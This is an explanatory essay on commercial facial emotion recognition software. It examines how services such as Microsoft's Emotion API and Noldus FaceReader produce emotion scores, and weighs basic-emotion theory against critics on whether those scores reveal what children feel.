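# Commercial facial emotion recognition as a measure of children's emotional states

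## What an emotion service returns and what would make it a measurement

Facial emotion recognition software assigns emotion labels or scores to an image of a face. An emotion service is a commercial version of this software, either sold as an online service that the customer's program accesses through an application programming interface (API) or as a package that runs on the customer's own computer. For each face, it typically returns a confidence vector, which is a list with one score for each emotion category, such as happiness, anger or fear.

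Most of the categories come from the psychologist Paul Ekman, who proposed that six basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) each have a distinctive facial expression that people recognise in every culture. He later added contempt. Schools and researchers have run emotion services on pictures of children and treated the scores as measures of what the children felt. This interpretation is disputed. Much of the dispute is about how facial expressions relate to feelings, but some of it is about how the software produces the scores.

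### From photograph to scores

Microsoft's Emotion API makes a good example because the company published a good deal about it. In the launch post of November 2015, Microsoft's *Happy?*, the staff writer Allison Linn described a tool that recognises "eight core emotional states" from universal expressions "that reflect those feelings". (Microsoft has since retired the feature, as it notes in Microsoft's *Face Detection Operations*.)

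A customer's program sent a photograph to Microsoft's servers. A separate Microsoft service, the Face API, first searched the picture for faces and returned the position and size of a rectangle around each. Software of this type then cuts out the rectangle, which removes posture, hands, the other people in the room and whatever they were all looking at, and rescales it to a fixed size. *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a research model built at Microsoft whose input is a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 brightness values.

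The crop then enters a neural network. The Microsoft researchers used ten convolution layers, which slide small filters across the image to pick out local patterns such as edges, and which combine those patterns into larger ones as the layers go on. Two further layers of 1,024 units each pool the results, and the network ends with eight raw numbers, one per category. A last step, the softmax, turns the raw numbers $z_1, \ldots, z_8$ into scores:

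$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{8} e^{z_j}}$$

Every score is then positive, and the eight scores add up to one. The network in the commercial product may have differed in detail, but Microsoft's *Emotion Recognition for MS Cognitive Services* describes the same design, a custom deep convolutional network, and points researchers to the same data set.

An archived demonstration from 2017, on Microsoft's *Cognitive Services* page, preserves some real output. The photograph contained four faces. One of them, in a square 52 pixels wide, received these scores (to four decimal places, highest first):

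| Category | Score |
|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.9589 |
| Neutral | 0.0223 |
| Sadness | 0.0090 |
| Disgust | 0.0063 |
| Anger | 0.0025 |
| Contempt | 0.0006 |
| Surprise | 0.0004 |
| Fear | 0.0001 |

This was the least clear-cut of the four. The other three faces each scored above 0.9999 for happiness.

In documentation quoted at the launch in eWeek's *Microsoft Machine Learning Advances to Sensing Emotions* (2015), Microsoft told developers to treat the highest-scoring category as the detected emotion, because it had normalised the scores to sum to one. Developers who wanted more certainty could ignore any face whose top score fell below a threshold they set.

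Normalising has a consequence that is easy to miss. The scores are shares of a fixed total, so one can rise only if others fall, and the service cannot return a low score on everything. A face that fits none of the eight categories still has a whole unit to spread among them, and "neutral" is the only place to put what does not belong elsewhere. Nor does 0.96 mean very happy. Magyar, Sinčák and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evaluation of Cloud-Based Facial Emotion Recognition Services*, tested six such products and point out that the numbers express confidence that an emotion is present in the face, not its intensity. A slight smile and a helpless laugh can both score 0.99. (Whether faces that score 0.96 turn out to be correctly labelled 96 times in a hundred is a further matter, calibration.)

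### Where the categories get their meaning

Before training, the network's eight outputs are interchangeable. One comes to represent happiness because engineers show the network thousands of labeled faces and adjust its weights until its scores match the labels. So the meaning of the score depends on who supplied the labels and what those people knew.

The faces for the Microsoft research model came from web searches that Pierre Luc Carrier and Aaron Courville had run, using emotion-related terms, for an earlier data set called FER. Human labellers had filtered the results, but the labels were poor. Barsoum and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 65%, so they hired crowd workers to relabel the faces at a going rate of one or two US cents a label. Ten workers looked at each face, and each had to pick exactly one of the eight categories, which psychologists call a forced choice. A worker who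 thought a face looked bored or shy could not record that. Microsoft reports that it used more than ten workers per image for the service itself.

The votes then became the training target. Suppose seven workers choose happiness for some face, two choose neutral and one chooses surprise. The target for that face is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with zero for everything else. In one version of the training, the engineers minimise the quantity

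$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i}\sum_{k=1}^{8} p_k^i \log q_k^i$$

where $p_k^i$ is the share of votes that category $k$ received for image $i$, and $q_k^i$ is the network's score. For any one image the quantity is smallest when the scores equal the vote shares. Barsoum and colleagues tried four ways of using the votes, and the two that drew on the whole distribution beat the usual method, which keeps only the majority label, by a little over one percentage point of accuracy.

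A perfect network of this kind would therefore predict how a panel of strangers would vote on a cropped photograph. The data set does not record what the people in the photographs felt, because nobody asked them. More images would bring the scores closer to the panel's votes but would add no information about what anyone felt.

The scores may still be some evidence of feeling. If strangers read feelings well from cropped faces, software that imitates them will too. But the software will also repeat any mistakes the strangers share, and checking its accuracy against their votes cannot reveal those mistakes.

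Microsoft was not unusual in this. Noldus trained FaceReader, a package common in behavioural research, on more than 100,000 hand-annotated images, according to its *FaceReader methodology note*. Hume AI, a voice and face analysis company, reports in *Turn human expression into measurements your AI can use* that its training data includes over 370,000 facial images, from a collection with more than a million human ratings.

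### Movement, judgement and feeling

An emotion score might be an attempt to measure the movement of a face, the expression as viewers judge it, or the felt emotion, and these can differ. For example, a nine-year-old girl who is embarrassed after giving a wrong answer in front of the class might smile. The corners of her mouth go up, and most people who saw a photograph of that moment would call her happy.

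The Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen developed in the 1970s, is a standard notation for facial movement. It breaks any expression into numbered action units (AUs), each corresponding to the contraction of one or more muscles. For example, AU4 lowers the brow, and AU12, the main component of a smile, pulls up the corner of the lip. FACS itself does not name emotions. A separate scheme by Ekman and Friesen assigns patterns of action units to seven emotions, according to iMotions, a company that sells facial analysis software to researchers.

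AiCure's *Emotional expressivity* gives one such table of patterns. It pairs happiness with AU6 (raised cheeks) and AU12, and sadness with AU1 (inner brows up), AU4 (brows lowered) and AU15 (lip corners down). Fear has seven units, and contempt has two, AU12 and AU14 (the muscle that makes a dimple). The girl in the example would score on AU12 and possibly AU6, and a coder could record this correctly without having any opinion about how she feels. Labeling AU6 and AU12 as happiness is an inference, and the table contains no evidence for it.

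Some products report facial expressions separately from emotional states. Affectiva (2025), whose engine iMotions uses, offers more than twenty classifiers for facial expressions, such as brow furrow and open mouth, and a separate set of nine emotional states. Microsoft's eight-score output had no such separation. Microsoft wrote about feelings in its launch post, trained the system on viewers' judgements, and gave customers a number labelled "happiness".

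### Reliability, validity and what would count as evidence

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed, and valid if it tracks what its user takes it to measure. A bathroom scale that shows the same figure every morning is reliable, but it is still not a valid measure of height.

The same program given the same photograph will normally return the same scores, but that is the most trivial test of reliability. Scores are harder to keep stable between two photographs taken a second apart, or when the same face is lit differently. Human labels can also be unreliable. Barsoum and colleagues took 10,000 images, treated the majority choice of ten workers as the correct answer, and checked how often smaller groups reached it. Groups of three agreed with it only 46% of the time, groups of five about 67%, and groups of seven more than 80%. One teacher's or researcher's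 opinion of a child's expression is therefore an unreliable standard, even for how the face looks to people.

Validity has to be shown separately for each target. A claim about movement should be tested against trained FACS coders who code the same images by hand. Skiendziel, Rösch and Schultheiss, in *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader*, correlated the software's output with manual coding for 20 action units. An earlier validation of the same product, *Automated facial coding* (2014), reports accuracy on emotion labels separately from agreement with FACS, which is sensible because success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

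Even at this level, the software can confuse the shape of a face with its movement. Noldus gives the example of a person whose most neutral image scores 0.3 for anger, and provides a correction that uses this score as the person's baseline. A school that submits only one photograph of each child can't make this correction because it has no baseline.

If a score is meant to show how viewers would judge an expression, it must be tested against the judgments of viewers who did not label the training images, using the kind of faces the customer plans to analyse. High agreement would validate the score as a substitute for these viewers' judgments. That is enough for some purposes, such as finding which of 5,000 photographs people would call smiling, because the task does not require knowing anyone's mood.

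A claim about felt emotion needs evidence from outside the face. Researchers can ask people what they felt, arrange an event that reliably produces a particular emotion, record signals such as skin conductance, or watch what people do next. All these methods are imperfect, and small children are not always good at reporting their states, so a convincing study would use more than one method and find that they agree. If a teacher is going to act on one child's score, the study would also have to show that the score works for individuals. A score can correlate weakly with emotion across a thousand children and still be wrong about most of the children in a given room.

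Whether an expression is posed or spontaneous also matters. People make posed expressions on request and spontaneous ones without being asked. Posed pictures are convenient for testing because the requested expression provides the reference label against which testers score the software. In the comparison by Magyar and colleagues, the people in both posed collections prepared beforehand. The 70 people in the Karolinska set, all between 20 and 30 years old, received descriptions of the emotions in advance so that they could practise, and the 67 models in the Radboud set trained their expressions with FACS. The six services did considerably better on these well-lit, rehearsed faces than on pictures from the internet.

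FaceReader's results give a sense of how much rehearsal can matter. Noldus reports that the software correctly classified every happy face in a standardised Dutch set posed by people who had trained for the task. Holzmann (2026) asked 108 adult volunteers to imitate, express, exaggerate or suppress emotions for a student research paper, *The accuracy of FaceReader in detecting human emotions from facial expressions*. Accuracy was at most 65% for happiness, 7% for sadness and 3% for fear. Both groups were following instructions, and people can frown on request while feeling little, so neither result directly shows how well FaceReader detects felt emotion.

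### Two ways to count errors

A single accuracy figure hides which mistakes the software makes. Two other figures are more useful, and people often confuse them. Sensitivity is the share of faces with a given reference label that the software gives that label. Positive predictive value is the share of the software's uses of a label that match the reference label. In symbols, where TP counts correct uses of the label, FN the faces that should have received it and did not, and FP the faces that received it wrongly:

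$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{positive predictive value} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Barsoum and colleagues published a full table of hits and misses for their best network, so its sensitivities are known. They counted a hit when the network's label matched the crowd's majority choice.

| Crowd's label | Sensitivity | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 94% | Neutral (2%) |
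| Neutral | 90% | Sadness (5%) |
| Surprise | 87% | Neutral (7%) |
| Anger | 82% | Neutral (10%) |
| Sadness | 68% | Neutral (23%) |
| Fear | 52% | Surprise (29%) |
| Disgust | 26% | Anger (58%) |
| Contempt | 4% | Neutral (54%) |

Barsoum and colleagues attribute the failures on disgust and contempt to a shortage of training examples. The percentages for contempt are consistent with one correct answer out of 24 test faces, so that last row is weak evidence.

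A teacher who receives the label "fear" for a pupil needs to know the positive predictive value, the share of "fear" labels that are correct, which depends on how common fear is among the faces in front of the camera. If viewers would call 20 of 1,000 photographed faces fearful, software with a sensitivity of 52% finds about ten of them. If it also wrongly labels 1% of the other 980 faces as fearful, that adds about ten more, so about half of its "fear" labels are wrong. If viewers would instead call 200 of the 1,000 faces fearful, software with the same error rates labels 104 of them correctly and eight other faces wrongly, and its positive predictive value is 93%. Test collections with equal numbers of each emotion resemble the second case more than the first. A provider can therefore report an accurate figure from such a collection that is of very little use to a school deciding how far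 to trust a rare label.

### What is on sale in 2026

Other commercial services remained available after Microsoft's withdrawal. Amazon's Rekognition returns a confidence from 0 to 100 for each emotion label, and Amazon warns on the service's reference page, *Emotion*, that the output does not determine a person's internal emotional state. MorphCast sells software that runs in a web browser and returns seven probabilities that always sum to one. A separate module places the face on scales of pleasantness and arousal and returns probabilities for 98 "affects", including bored and contemptuous. The Chinese provider Face++ advertises confidence scores for "several kinds of emotions" in *Emotion Recognition*; Magyar and colleagues listed seven when they tested it.

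Other providers' scores do not have to add up to a fixed total. Google rates each emotion in words, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In the sample response in Google Cloud's *Detecting faces*, two of the three faces are rated "very unlikely" for all four emotions, a result that Microsoft's format could not express. FaceReader reports intensities between 0 and 1, and in Noldus' worked example a single face scores 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, which add up to 1.5. A "sad" score of 0.4 from FaceReader is therefore a different quantity from a "sad" score of 0.4 from MorphCast.

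Hume AI has moved furthest from Ekman's list. According to its *Expression Measurement API*, the current version scores faces against 48 names for expressions and 27 descriptions of visible features such as a smile. For the version Hume AI closed in June 2026, its *Expression Measurement API FAQ* explained that a score reflected how likely an average person would be to use a given word for the expression, which is a claim about viewers.

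| Service | Emotion categories for faces |
|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | Happy, sad, angry, confused, disgusted, surprised, calm, fear, unknown |
| Google Cloud Vision | Joy, sorrow, anger, surprise |
| Face++ | Anger, disgust, fear, happiness, neutral, sadness, surprise (as Magyar and colleagues list them) |
| MorphCast | Angry, disgust, fear, happy, neutral, sad, surprise; also 98 affects |
| FaceReader, from Noldus | Happy, sad, angry, surprised, scared, disgusted, neutral, contempt |
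| iMotions, with the Affectiva engine | Joy, anger, fear, surprise, sadness, contempt, disgust |
| Hume AI | 48 expression names |

The lists differ on contempt. It appears in Noldus' current feature list and among the seven "core emotions" in iMotions' *Facial Expression Analysis*, but not among the main categories at Amazon, Google or MorphCast. Psychologists disagree about contempt too. The lists also differ on confusion, which Amazon includes and which would interest a teacher. The services use the same emotion words for older children as for adults, but Noldus has a separate version for infants of 6 to 24 months. According to Noldus' *An Introduction to FaceReader*, this version analyses action units, valence and arousal, and cannot detect the basic expressions.

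### Three positions

Supporters of basic-emotion theory hold that a few evolved emotions each have a distinctive expression across cultures, so software that accurately identifies the expression provides evidence of the feeling. Constructionists hold that the way people feel and show emotions varies with the person and the situation, so no facial configuration marks a particular emotion, and a score based on the face alone cannot establish one. Others claim only that software can measure facial movements or predict which emotion viewers will see in a face, and that inferring a child's feelings from either requires a different kind of evidence.

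## The case that faces reveal a small set of emotions

Basic-emotion theory holds that emotions evolved because they helped our ancestors deal quickly with recurring situations, such as a sudden danger, a loss or a fight (Ekman, 1992, *An Argument for Basic Emotions*). Ekman describes these emotions as starting quickly, ending soon, and arising whether or not the person wants them. The nine characteristics he lists include a distinctive universal signal, for which his strongest evidence comes from the face, and coherence, meaning that the different parts of the response occur together. If they do, a camera that records one part provides indirect evidence about the rest.

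Ekman called his 1992 paper more a research agenda than a theory and promised to mark where he was guessing.

### Families of expressions and display rules

Ekman describes each emotion as having a family of related expressions. He and Friesen described more than 60 expressions of anger. All share lowered brows that draw together, a raised upper eyelid and tight lips, but the mouth may be pressed shut or open in a square. Ekman attributes the common core to evolution, and the variations to learning, individual biology and the situation. He also doubts that the borders between families are fuzzy, which suits a classifier that has to give every face one label.

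The same expression can accompany different emotions. Ekman (1993) reports in *Facial Expression and Emotion* that amusement, relief, pride, sensory pleasure and exhilaration share one form of smile, so even a perfect reader of expressions could not tell a proud child from a relieved one.

People also control their facial expressions. Ekman and Friesen explained this with display rules, "culture-specific prescriptions about who can show which emotions, to whom, and when". A boy who smiles at his grandmother over a present he dislikes is following one. Other rules call for exaggeration, as when a guest acts more delighted than she is. Ekman used display rules to explain why people in two countries may show different expressions in the same situation even though the link between emotion and expression is the same in both.

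Display rules could easily make the theory impossible to disprove, because any match between cultures can be counted as evidence that expressions are universal and any difference can be explained by a display rule. Ekman guarded against this by saying what would count against him. In 1993 he wrote that nobody had found a picture that at least 70% of one cultural group judged as one of the core emotions and a similar share of another group judged as a different one.

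### The New Guinea study

By the late 1960s, Ekman and the psychologist Carroll Izard had each found that people in many literate countries chose the same emotion words for the same photographs. But these people could all have learned the expressions from films and magazines. So in 1967, as Ekman (1999) recounts in *Facial Expressions*, he went to Papua New Guinea to work with the South Fore, most of whom had seen few or no outsiders and none of whom had seen a film or photograph.

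Emotion words worked badly among the Fore. Penn State's textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reproduces results from a 1969 paper in which Ekman, Friesen and a colleague compared people in five places. At least 82% of every group gave the expected word for happy faces. For fearful faces, 88% of people in the United States did so, but 46% or 54% of the Fore did, depending on the language they answered in. When they answered in Fore, 56% called the sad face angry.

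In their famous study, *Constants across cultures in the face and emotion*, Ekman and Friesen (1971) dropped the word list. A translator told each person a very short story and asked them to point to the face that fitted it. In the fear story, somebody is alone in a house with no knife, axe or bow, and a wild pig is standing in the doorway. Adults chose from three photographs and children from two. The ranges below come from Penn State and cover the different sets of photographs used with each story.

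| Story | Adults choosing the expected face | Children choosing the expected face |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 86–100% | 87–100% |
| Anger | 82–87% | 90% |
| Sadness | 69–87% | 76–89% |
| Disgust | 77–89% | 78–95% |
| Surprise | 65–71% | 95–100% |
| Fear, no surprised face on offer | 64–87% | 88–100% |
| Fear, surprised face on offer | 28–52% | not tried |

Guessing would give 33% for adults and 50% for children, so most of these results are well above chance, and the people tested could hardly have learned the expressions from the media. But when the choices included a surprised face, adults often failed to choose the fearful one for the pig story, and the lowest figure, 28% of 57 people, is below chance. Four of the six stories also named the emotion (the man whose friends have come "is happy"), so part of the task was matching a word to a face.

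Penn State says that the children seemed to do better than the adults. At least some of that difference comes from the children having fewer photographs to choose from. In one version of the sadness story, 81% of adults picked the right face out of three, and 85% of children picked it out of two. After a standard correction for guessing, (score − chance) / (1 − chance), both figures come to about 70%. The children's answers are evidence that children can read these expressions, but they don't establish whether children's own faces show what they feel.

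Critics suspected that Ekman had steered his participants. His best answer is a replication by the anthropologist Karl Heider and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who expected him to be wrong. They used his method with the Dani, an even more isolated people in the western half of New Guinea, and got nearly identical results. Ekman also filmed some of the South Fore showing how their faces would look in the stories. American viewers could tell which emotion they meant, again except for fear and surprise.

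### Ten countries, then twenty-one

Ekman and Friesen (1986), in *A New Pan-Cultural Facial Expression of Emotion*, again tested people in literate countries, this time with a more controlled set of pictures. They mainly wanted to study contempt, but they also retested the six original emotions. Models contracted particular muscles on instruction, and the researchers checked each photograph with FACS. Then 554 college students in ten places, including Estonia, Japan, Turkey and West Sumatra, saw each picture for ten seconds and picked one of seven emotion words.

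Across all ten places, 90.1% of the students chose the expected word for happiness, 89.5% for surprise, 85.8% for sadness, 80.4% for fear, and 73.8% for both disgust and anger. Random guessing would produce the expected word 14% of the time. Students in each country judged three photographs of each emotion, and a majority chose the expected emotion in 178 of the 180 cases. Agreement varied by country. In a 1987 paper on the same ten places, which Penn State also reproduces, agreement on fear ranged from 65% in Japan to 91% in Estonia.

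In his 1999 review, Ekman compiled studies of this type from 21 countries (he counted one mixed African group as a country). The majority chose the expected word for happiness, sadness and disgust in all 21, for surprise in 20, for fear in 19 and for anger in 18. Gendron et al. and other critics object to the methods of the early tests, especially the fixed lists of words. Ekman replies that when James Russell, a prominent critic, let Canadians, Greeks and Japanese use their own words, the most common answer was the expected one in 17 of 18 cases.

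This much agreement is hard to reconcile with the idea that every culture invents its own expressions. But the agreement was about photographs. The models in 1986 moved specific facial muscles on instruction and didn't have to feel anything. An answer counted as "correct" if it matched the emotion Ekman and Friesen expected those movements to show.

### Faces that nobody posed

Ekman and Friesen also studied spontaneous expressions. They used a hidden camera to record students in Tokyo and California watching a neutral travelogue and then stressful films of surgery and accidents. Coders who did not know which film was playing measured the students' facial movements. When watching alone, the Japanese and American students made much the same movements at the same moments. A scientist in a white coat later sat with each student during a stressful film, and the Japanese students then showed more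 positive expressions and fewer negative ones than the Americans, as a display rule about authority would predict.

This is better evidence than the photographs, because the emotion came from a film instead of an instruction, but it is still indirect. A fifth of the students showed no facial activity. Ekman never analysed what the students said they had felt, because he thought the rules that made them hide feelings from the scientist would also affect their answers to the scientist's questionnaire. He relied instead on earlier research in which the same films had produced the same physiological response in both countries.

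If people mask their feelings in front of an authority figure, a pupil's face is less informative when a teacher is in the room. This follows from basic-emotion theory itself, and it should concern anyone who wants to use the theory in a school.

Two later studies did compare expressions with reported feelings. Willibald Ruch found high correlations among German participants when he compared each person only with themselves and aggregated the data. Erika Rosenberg and Ekman found a strong relationship when they helped people recall what they had felt at particular moments. Both results support the theory, but aggregation reduces error by averaging many observations, which a school cannot do with one photograph of a child.

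In 1999, Ekman concluded that specific emotions are universally connected with particular facial configurations, but he accepted that people can suppress an expression or put one on without feeling the emotion.

### Six million videos

The largest study in this tradition used software in place of human judges. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) studied which expressions people make in situations such as weddings and sporting competitions. They ran a neural network over six million public videos from 144 countries, according to Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021). Each of the 16 expressions was associated with a distinct set of contexts, and these associations were 70% preserved across 12 world regions. In a university news story by Anwar, Dacher Keltner said the result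 supports Darwin's theory that people everywhere express emotion in their faces.

The 70% figure measures how similar the pattern of associations is from one region to another, not the share of faces the network read correctly. The study also couldn't measure how many people felt what their faces suggested, because the researchers had only the videos. ZME Science reports that the network learned its categories from faces tagged by English speakers in India, so its scores, like Microsoft's, predict viewers' labels. The study makes it difficult to maintain that expressions are arbitrary, but it is much less of a problem for the view that people make the expressions a situation calls for, such as smiling at a wedding because guests are expected to.

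*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* comes closer to measuring felt emotion, because participants reported how they felt. The researchers collected 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 evocative videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. Facial expressions predicted at least 12 dimensions of reported experience, "despite massive individual differences in experience". Many facial movements accompanied similar experiences in Japan and the Western countries but differed in intensity, which again looks like an effect of display rules.

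### A longer list of emotions

Some supporters of this view no longer think the set of emotions is small. Paul Ekman Group's *Universal Emotions* still names seven universal emotions, each with distinctive signals. Keltner and Monroy (2026), in *The expression of awe*, keep the evolutionary core of the theory but describe the research on six emotions as a first wave. They hold that there are many more than six emotions, that each is a family of related states with no fixed essence, and that people express them with the voice, gaze and posture as well as the face.

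Keltner and Monroy give awe as an example. In one study they review, people from five countries imagined suddenly coming upon a huge waterfall and showed how they would react. They raised their eyebrows, smiled, dropped their jaws and moved their heads back, and the expressions overlapped in 63% of their elements across the five cultures. Keltner and Monroy acknowledge that there is little evidence on spontaneous awe.

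*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* also goes well beyond six, reporting 28 dimensions of facial expression. The expressions for 12 emotion concepts had matching meanings in all six countries studied. Those 12 included boredom and concentration, neither of which was on Microsoft's list.

These revisions strengthen the theory but weaken the case for the products. If there are twenty or more emotions, and each is a pattern of face, voice and posture that unfolds over time, then a service that crops a still photograph to the face and offers eight labels discards most of the pattern.

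### From the theory to the product

In its classic form, though, the theory closely fits what an emotion recognition service does. If every basic emotion has its own expression, a classifier that identifies expressions also detects emotions.

Microsoft assumed that expressions are universal. Its documentation, which eWeek quoted at the launch, described the service's emotions as "communicated cross-culturally and universally via the same basic facial expressions". These emotions included contempt, though Ekman thought the evidence for it was less firm than for anger or fear. According to eWeek's summary, the service was meant to determine how people in a picture felt when it was taken.

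By this reasoning, a nine-year-old makes the same expressions as an adult because they belong to the whole species, so engineers only have to make sure that the software can handle smaller, rounder faces. Ekman and Friesen offered some support in 1986, when they recalled finding that age made no difference to how people judged the main expressions from about five years upwards. But this result, too, is about judging faces. Ekman considered the way emotions change over the life course central to understanding them, and he did not claim that they appear fully formed early in life.

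### How well the software reads posed adult faces

Software recognises posed expressions on adult faces fairly well, and this is the easiest part of the argument to test. Skiendziel and colleagues checked FaceReader 7's emotion labels on videos of 80 adults, whose average age was about 23. The adults copied reference pictures, using a mirror and an experimenter's feedback, and repeated any expression that was not good enough. FaceReader gave the intended label to 79% of the videos, compared with 17% expected from guessing. It recognised every happy expression and 84% of the angry ones, but only 51% of the fearful ones. It labelled about a third of the fearful faces as surprised, a confusion that the adults in New Guinea also showed. Tests of older FaceReader versions on other sets of pictures had reported 88% and 90% overall.

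A comparison of three products shows how much the results depend on the pictures. *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions* (Küntzler, Höfling and Alpers, 2021) tested FaceReader, Face++ and Microsoft's Azure Face API on 1,246 posed photographs from four laboratory collections, and then on 1,387 stills from films such as the Harry Potter series. Trained coders assigned the reference labels for the stills, working from scenes that a program had found by searching subtitles for emotional words.

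| | FaceReader | Azure | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posed photographs, correct | 97% | 81% | 79% |
| Film stills, correct where the software gave a result | 31% | 57% | 32% |
| Film stills with no usable result | 74% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Sensitivity to fear, posed photographs | 88% | 46% | 40% |
| Sensitivity to fear, film stills | 0% | 3% | 18% |

The accuracy figures leave out the faces that the software could not process. If those faces are counted as failures, FaceReader was right on only about 8% of all the film stills, Azure on 45% and Face++ on 32%. FaceReader had the best laboratory score of the three but did worst on these more natural pictures.

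Küntzler and colleagues had 101 volunteers rate samples of the same images, and the volunteers also found the film stills harder than the posed photographs. FaceReader beat the volunteers on the posed photographs, and Azure roughly matched them on the stills. These results support the claim that commercial software can read some acted expressions as well as people do.

### From a posed face to a felt emotion

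A high score on posed faces shows that software can name the expression a person was trying to make. To detect anger in a classroom, angry children must also make the angry expression, and they must do so considerably more often than children who are not angry. Leaving aside lucky errors, the share of angry children that the software finds is

$$P(\text{angry label}\mid\text{anger}) \approx P(\text{angry face}\mid\text{anger}) \times P(\text{angry label}\mid\text{angry face})$$

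Tests on posed faces estimate only the last term, which was 96% for FaceReader in the three-product comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of angry pupils make an angry face. The software would then find about 38% of angry pupils, and a perfect classifier would find 40%. Better software can hardly help, because most of the angry pupils in this example don't make an angry face. The formula also leaves out pupils who frown for some other reason, such as a hard sum, and are labelled angry anyway.

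Küntzler and colleagues accept that their test does not measure true emotion, which they write would require an additional criterion, such as people's ratings of what they are feeling at the time. They cite only a few results of that kind, and these are mixed. Höfling and colleagues found that the software's output correlated strongly with people's own ratings when they watched pleasant scenes, but found no evidence that it could detect spontaneous reactions to unpleasant ones.

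## The case that faces do not reveal emotions reliably

How many angry pupils an emotion service would find depends on how often angry people make an angry face. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the published research on this question in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, concentrating on the six emotions on Ekman's original list. They conclude that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not nearly often enough for anyone to infer an emotion from a face.

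The lead author, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, is a prominent constructionist. Her co-authors had more mixed views, and two of them, Ralph Adolphs and Seth Pollak, had published earlier studies that assumed emotions have distinctive expressions. The review lists those studies among its bad examples. It targets what it calls the common view, that a person's emotional state is readable from the face, and the group says it is not judging Ekman's theory. One of the review's examples of the common view is Microsoft's description of the Emotion API.

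### What a scowl has to do

Someone who sees a scowl and concludes that the person is angry is reasoning backwards from an effect to a cause, which Barrett and colleagues call a reverse inference. The probability that matters is that of anger given a scowl. Most experiments measure the probability of a scowl given anger, which is a different number. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

$$P(\text{anger}\mid\text{scowl}) = \frac{P(\text{scowl}\mid\text{anger})\,P(\text{anger})}{P(\text{scowl}\mid\text{anger})\,P(\text{anger}) + P(\text{scowl}\mid\text{no anger})\,P(\text{no anger})}$$

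Two of the review's four criteria are reliability and specificity. Reliability here means that people usually scowl when they are angry, which is closer to sensitivity than to the usual sense of reliability, consistency across repeated measurements. A rate of 70% to 90% counts as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. These cutoffs come from a 1999 paper by Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner, a defender of basic-emotion theory. Specificity means that people seldom scowl when they are not angry. A scowl fails this test if people also make it when they are confused, concentrating or suffering from indigestion.

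Generalisability means that the pattern holds in other populations and outside the laboratory. If researchers found it only in healthy American adults, they could call a scowl an expression of anger only in that group. Validity requires evidence, independent of the face, that the scowling people were angry. Barrett and colleagues grade the research on the other three criteria because, they say, studies almost never address validity.

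Reliability determines how much anger a school would miss by looking for scowls, and specificity affects how likely a scowling pupil is to be angry. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pupils are angry and that a quarter of them scowl, which gives 25 angry scowls. If 1% of the other 900 pupils also scowl, that adds nine, and 74% of the scowling pupils are angry. If the pupils are working on hard sums and 10% of the others scowl, that adds 90, and the share falls to 22%. Reliability is a weak 25% in both cases, with 75 angry pupils not scowling.

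The review has little data on specificity, and it rates the specificity of adults' expressions as "unknown" because most studies never published how often people make the face without the emotion. The critics have therefore shown that people are often angry without scowling, but they have much less data on how often people scowl without being angry. This gap weakens their case, but it is a bigger problem for commercial emotion recognition products, whose output depends on the missing number.

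### How often the predicted face appears

In a typical experiment, researchers show people a film clip or photograph meant to provoke a particular emotion, ask them what they felt, and code their facial movements from video. The psychologists Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols have pooled such experiments more than once. Their 2018 analysis, which Barrett and colleagues cite, covered 76 studies and 4,487 people. On average, people made the predicted movements in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion.

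Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions*, separated complete expressions from partial ones. In studies that used FACS to measure the full expression, it accompanied the emotion in about one episode in eight on average (0.13). When they also counted partial expressions, such as lowered brows without tight lips, the average rose to 0.23. The estimated correlation between how intensely people reported an emotion and how intensely they made the matching face was 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise, and results varied from sample to sample.

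A correlation of 0.30 means that differences in reported feeling account for about 9% of the differences in expression. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, it is also possible to work out how much an expression reveals about one person:

$$P(\text{feeling above median}\mid\text{expression above median}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.30)}{\pi} \approx 0.60$$

Tossing a coin would give 0.50.

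Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They say the association is as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and exceeds 76% of the pooled effects reported in personality and social psychology. They also argue that Durán and Fernández-Dols understated the association. The main analyses left out studies that compare each person only with themselves, and the main analysis of happiness left out studies of "amusement".

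Much of this disagreement is about what "reliably" means. Witkower and colleagues mean that the link between emotion and expression is real and large by the standards of their field, and they are right. The critics mean that people make the expected face most of the time they feel an emotion, which they don't. A correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a theory about how expressions evolved, but it makes a single child's score of very little use to a teacher.

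Their complaint about the excluded studies could matter more for software. People differ in how expressive they are, and comparing each person with themselves, as Willibald Ruch did with his German participants, removes that source of noise. A program with many recordings of the same child might be able to make this comparison, but a program that receives a single photograph cannot.

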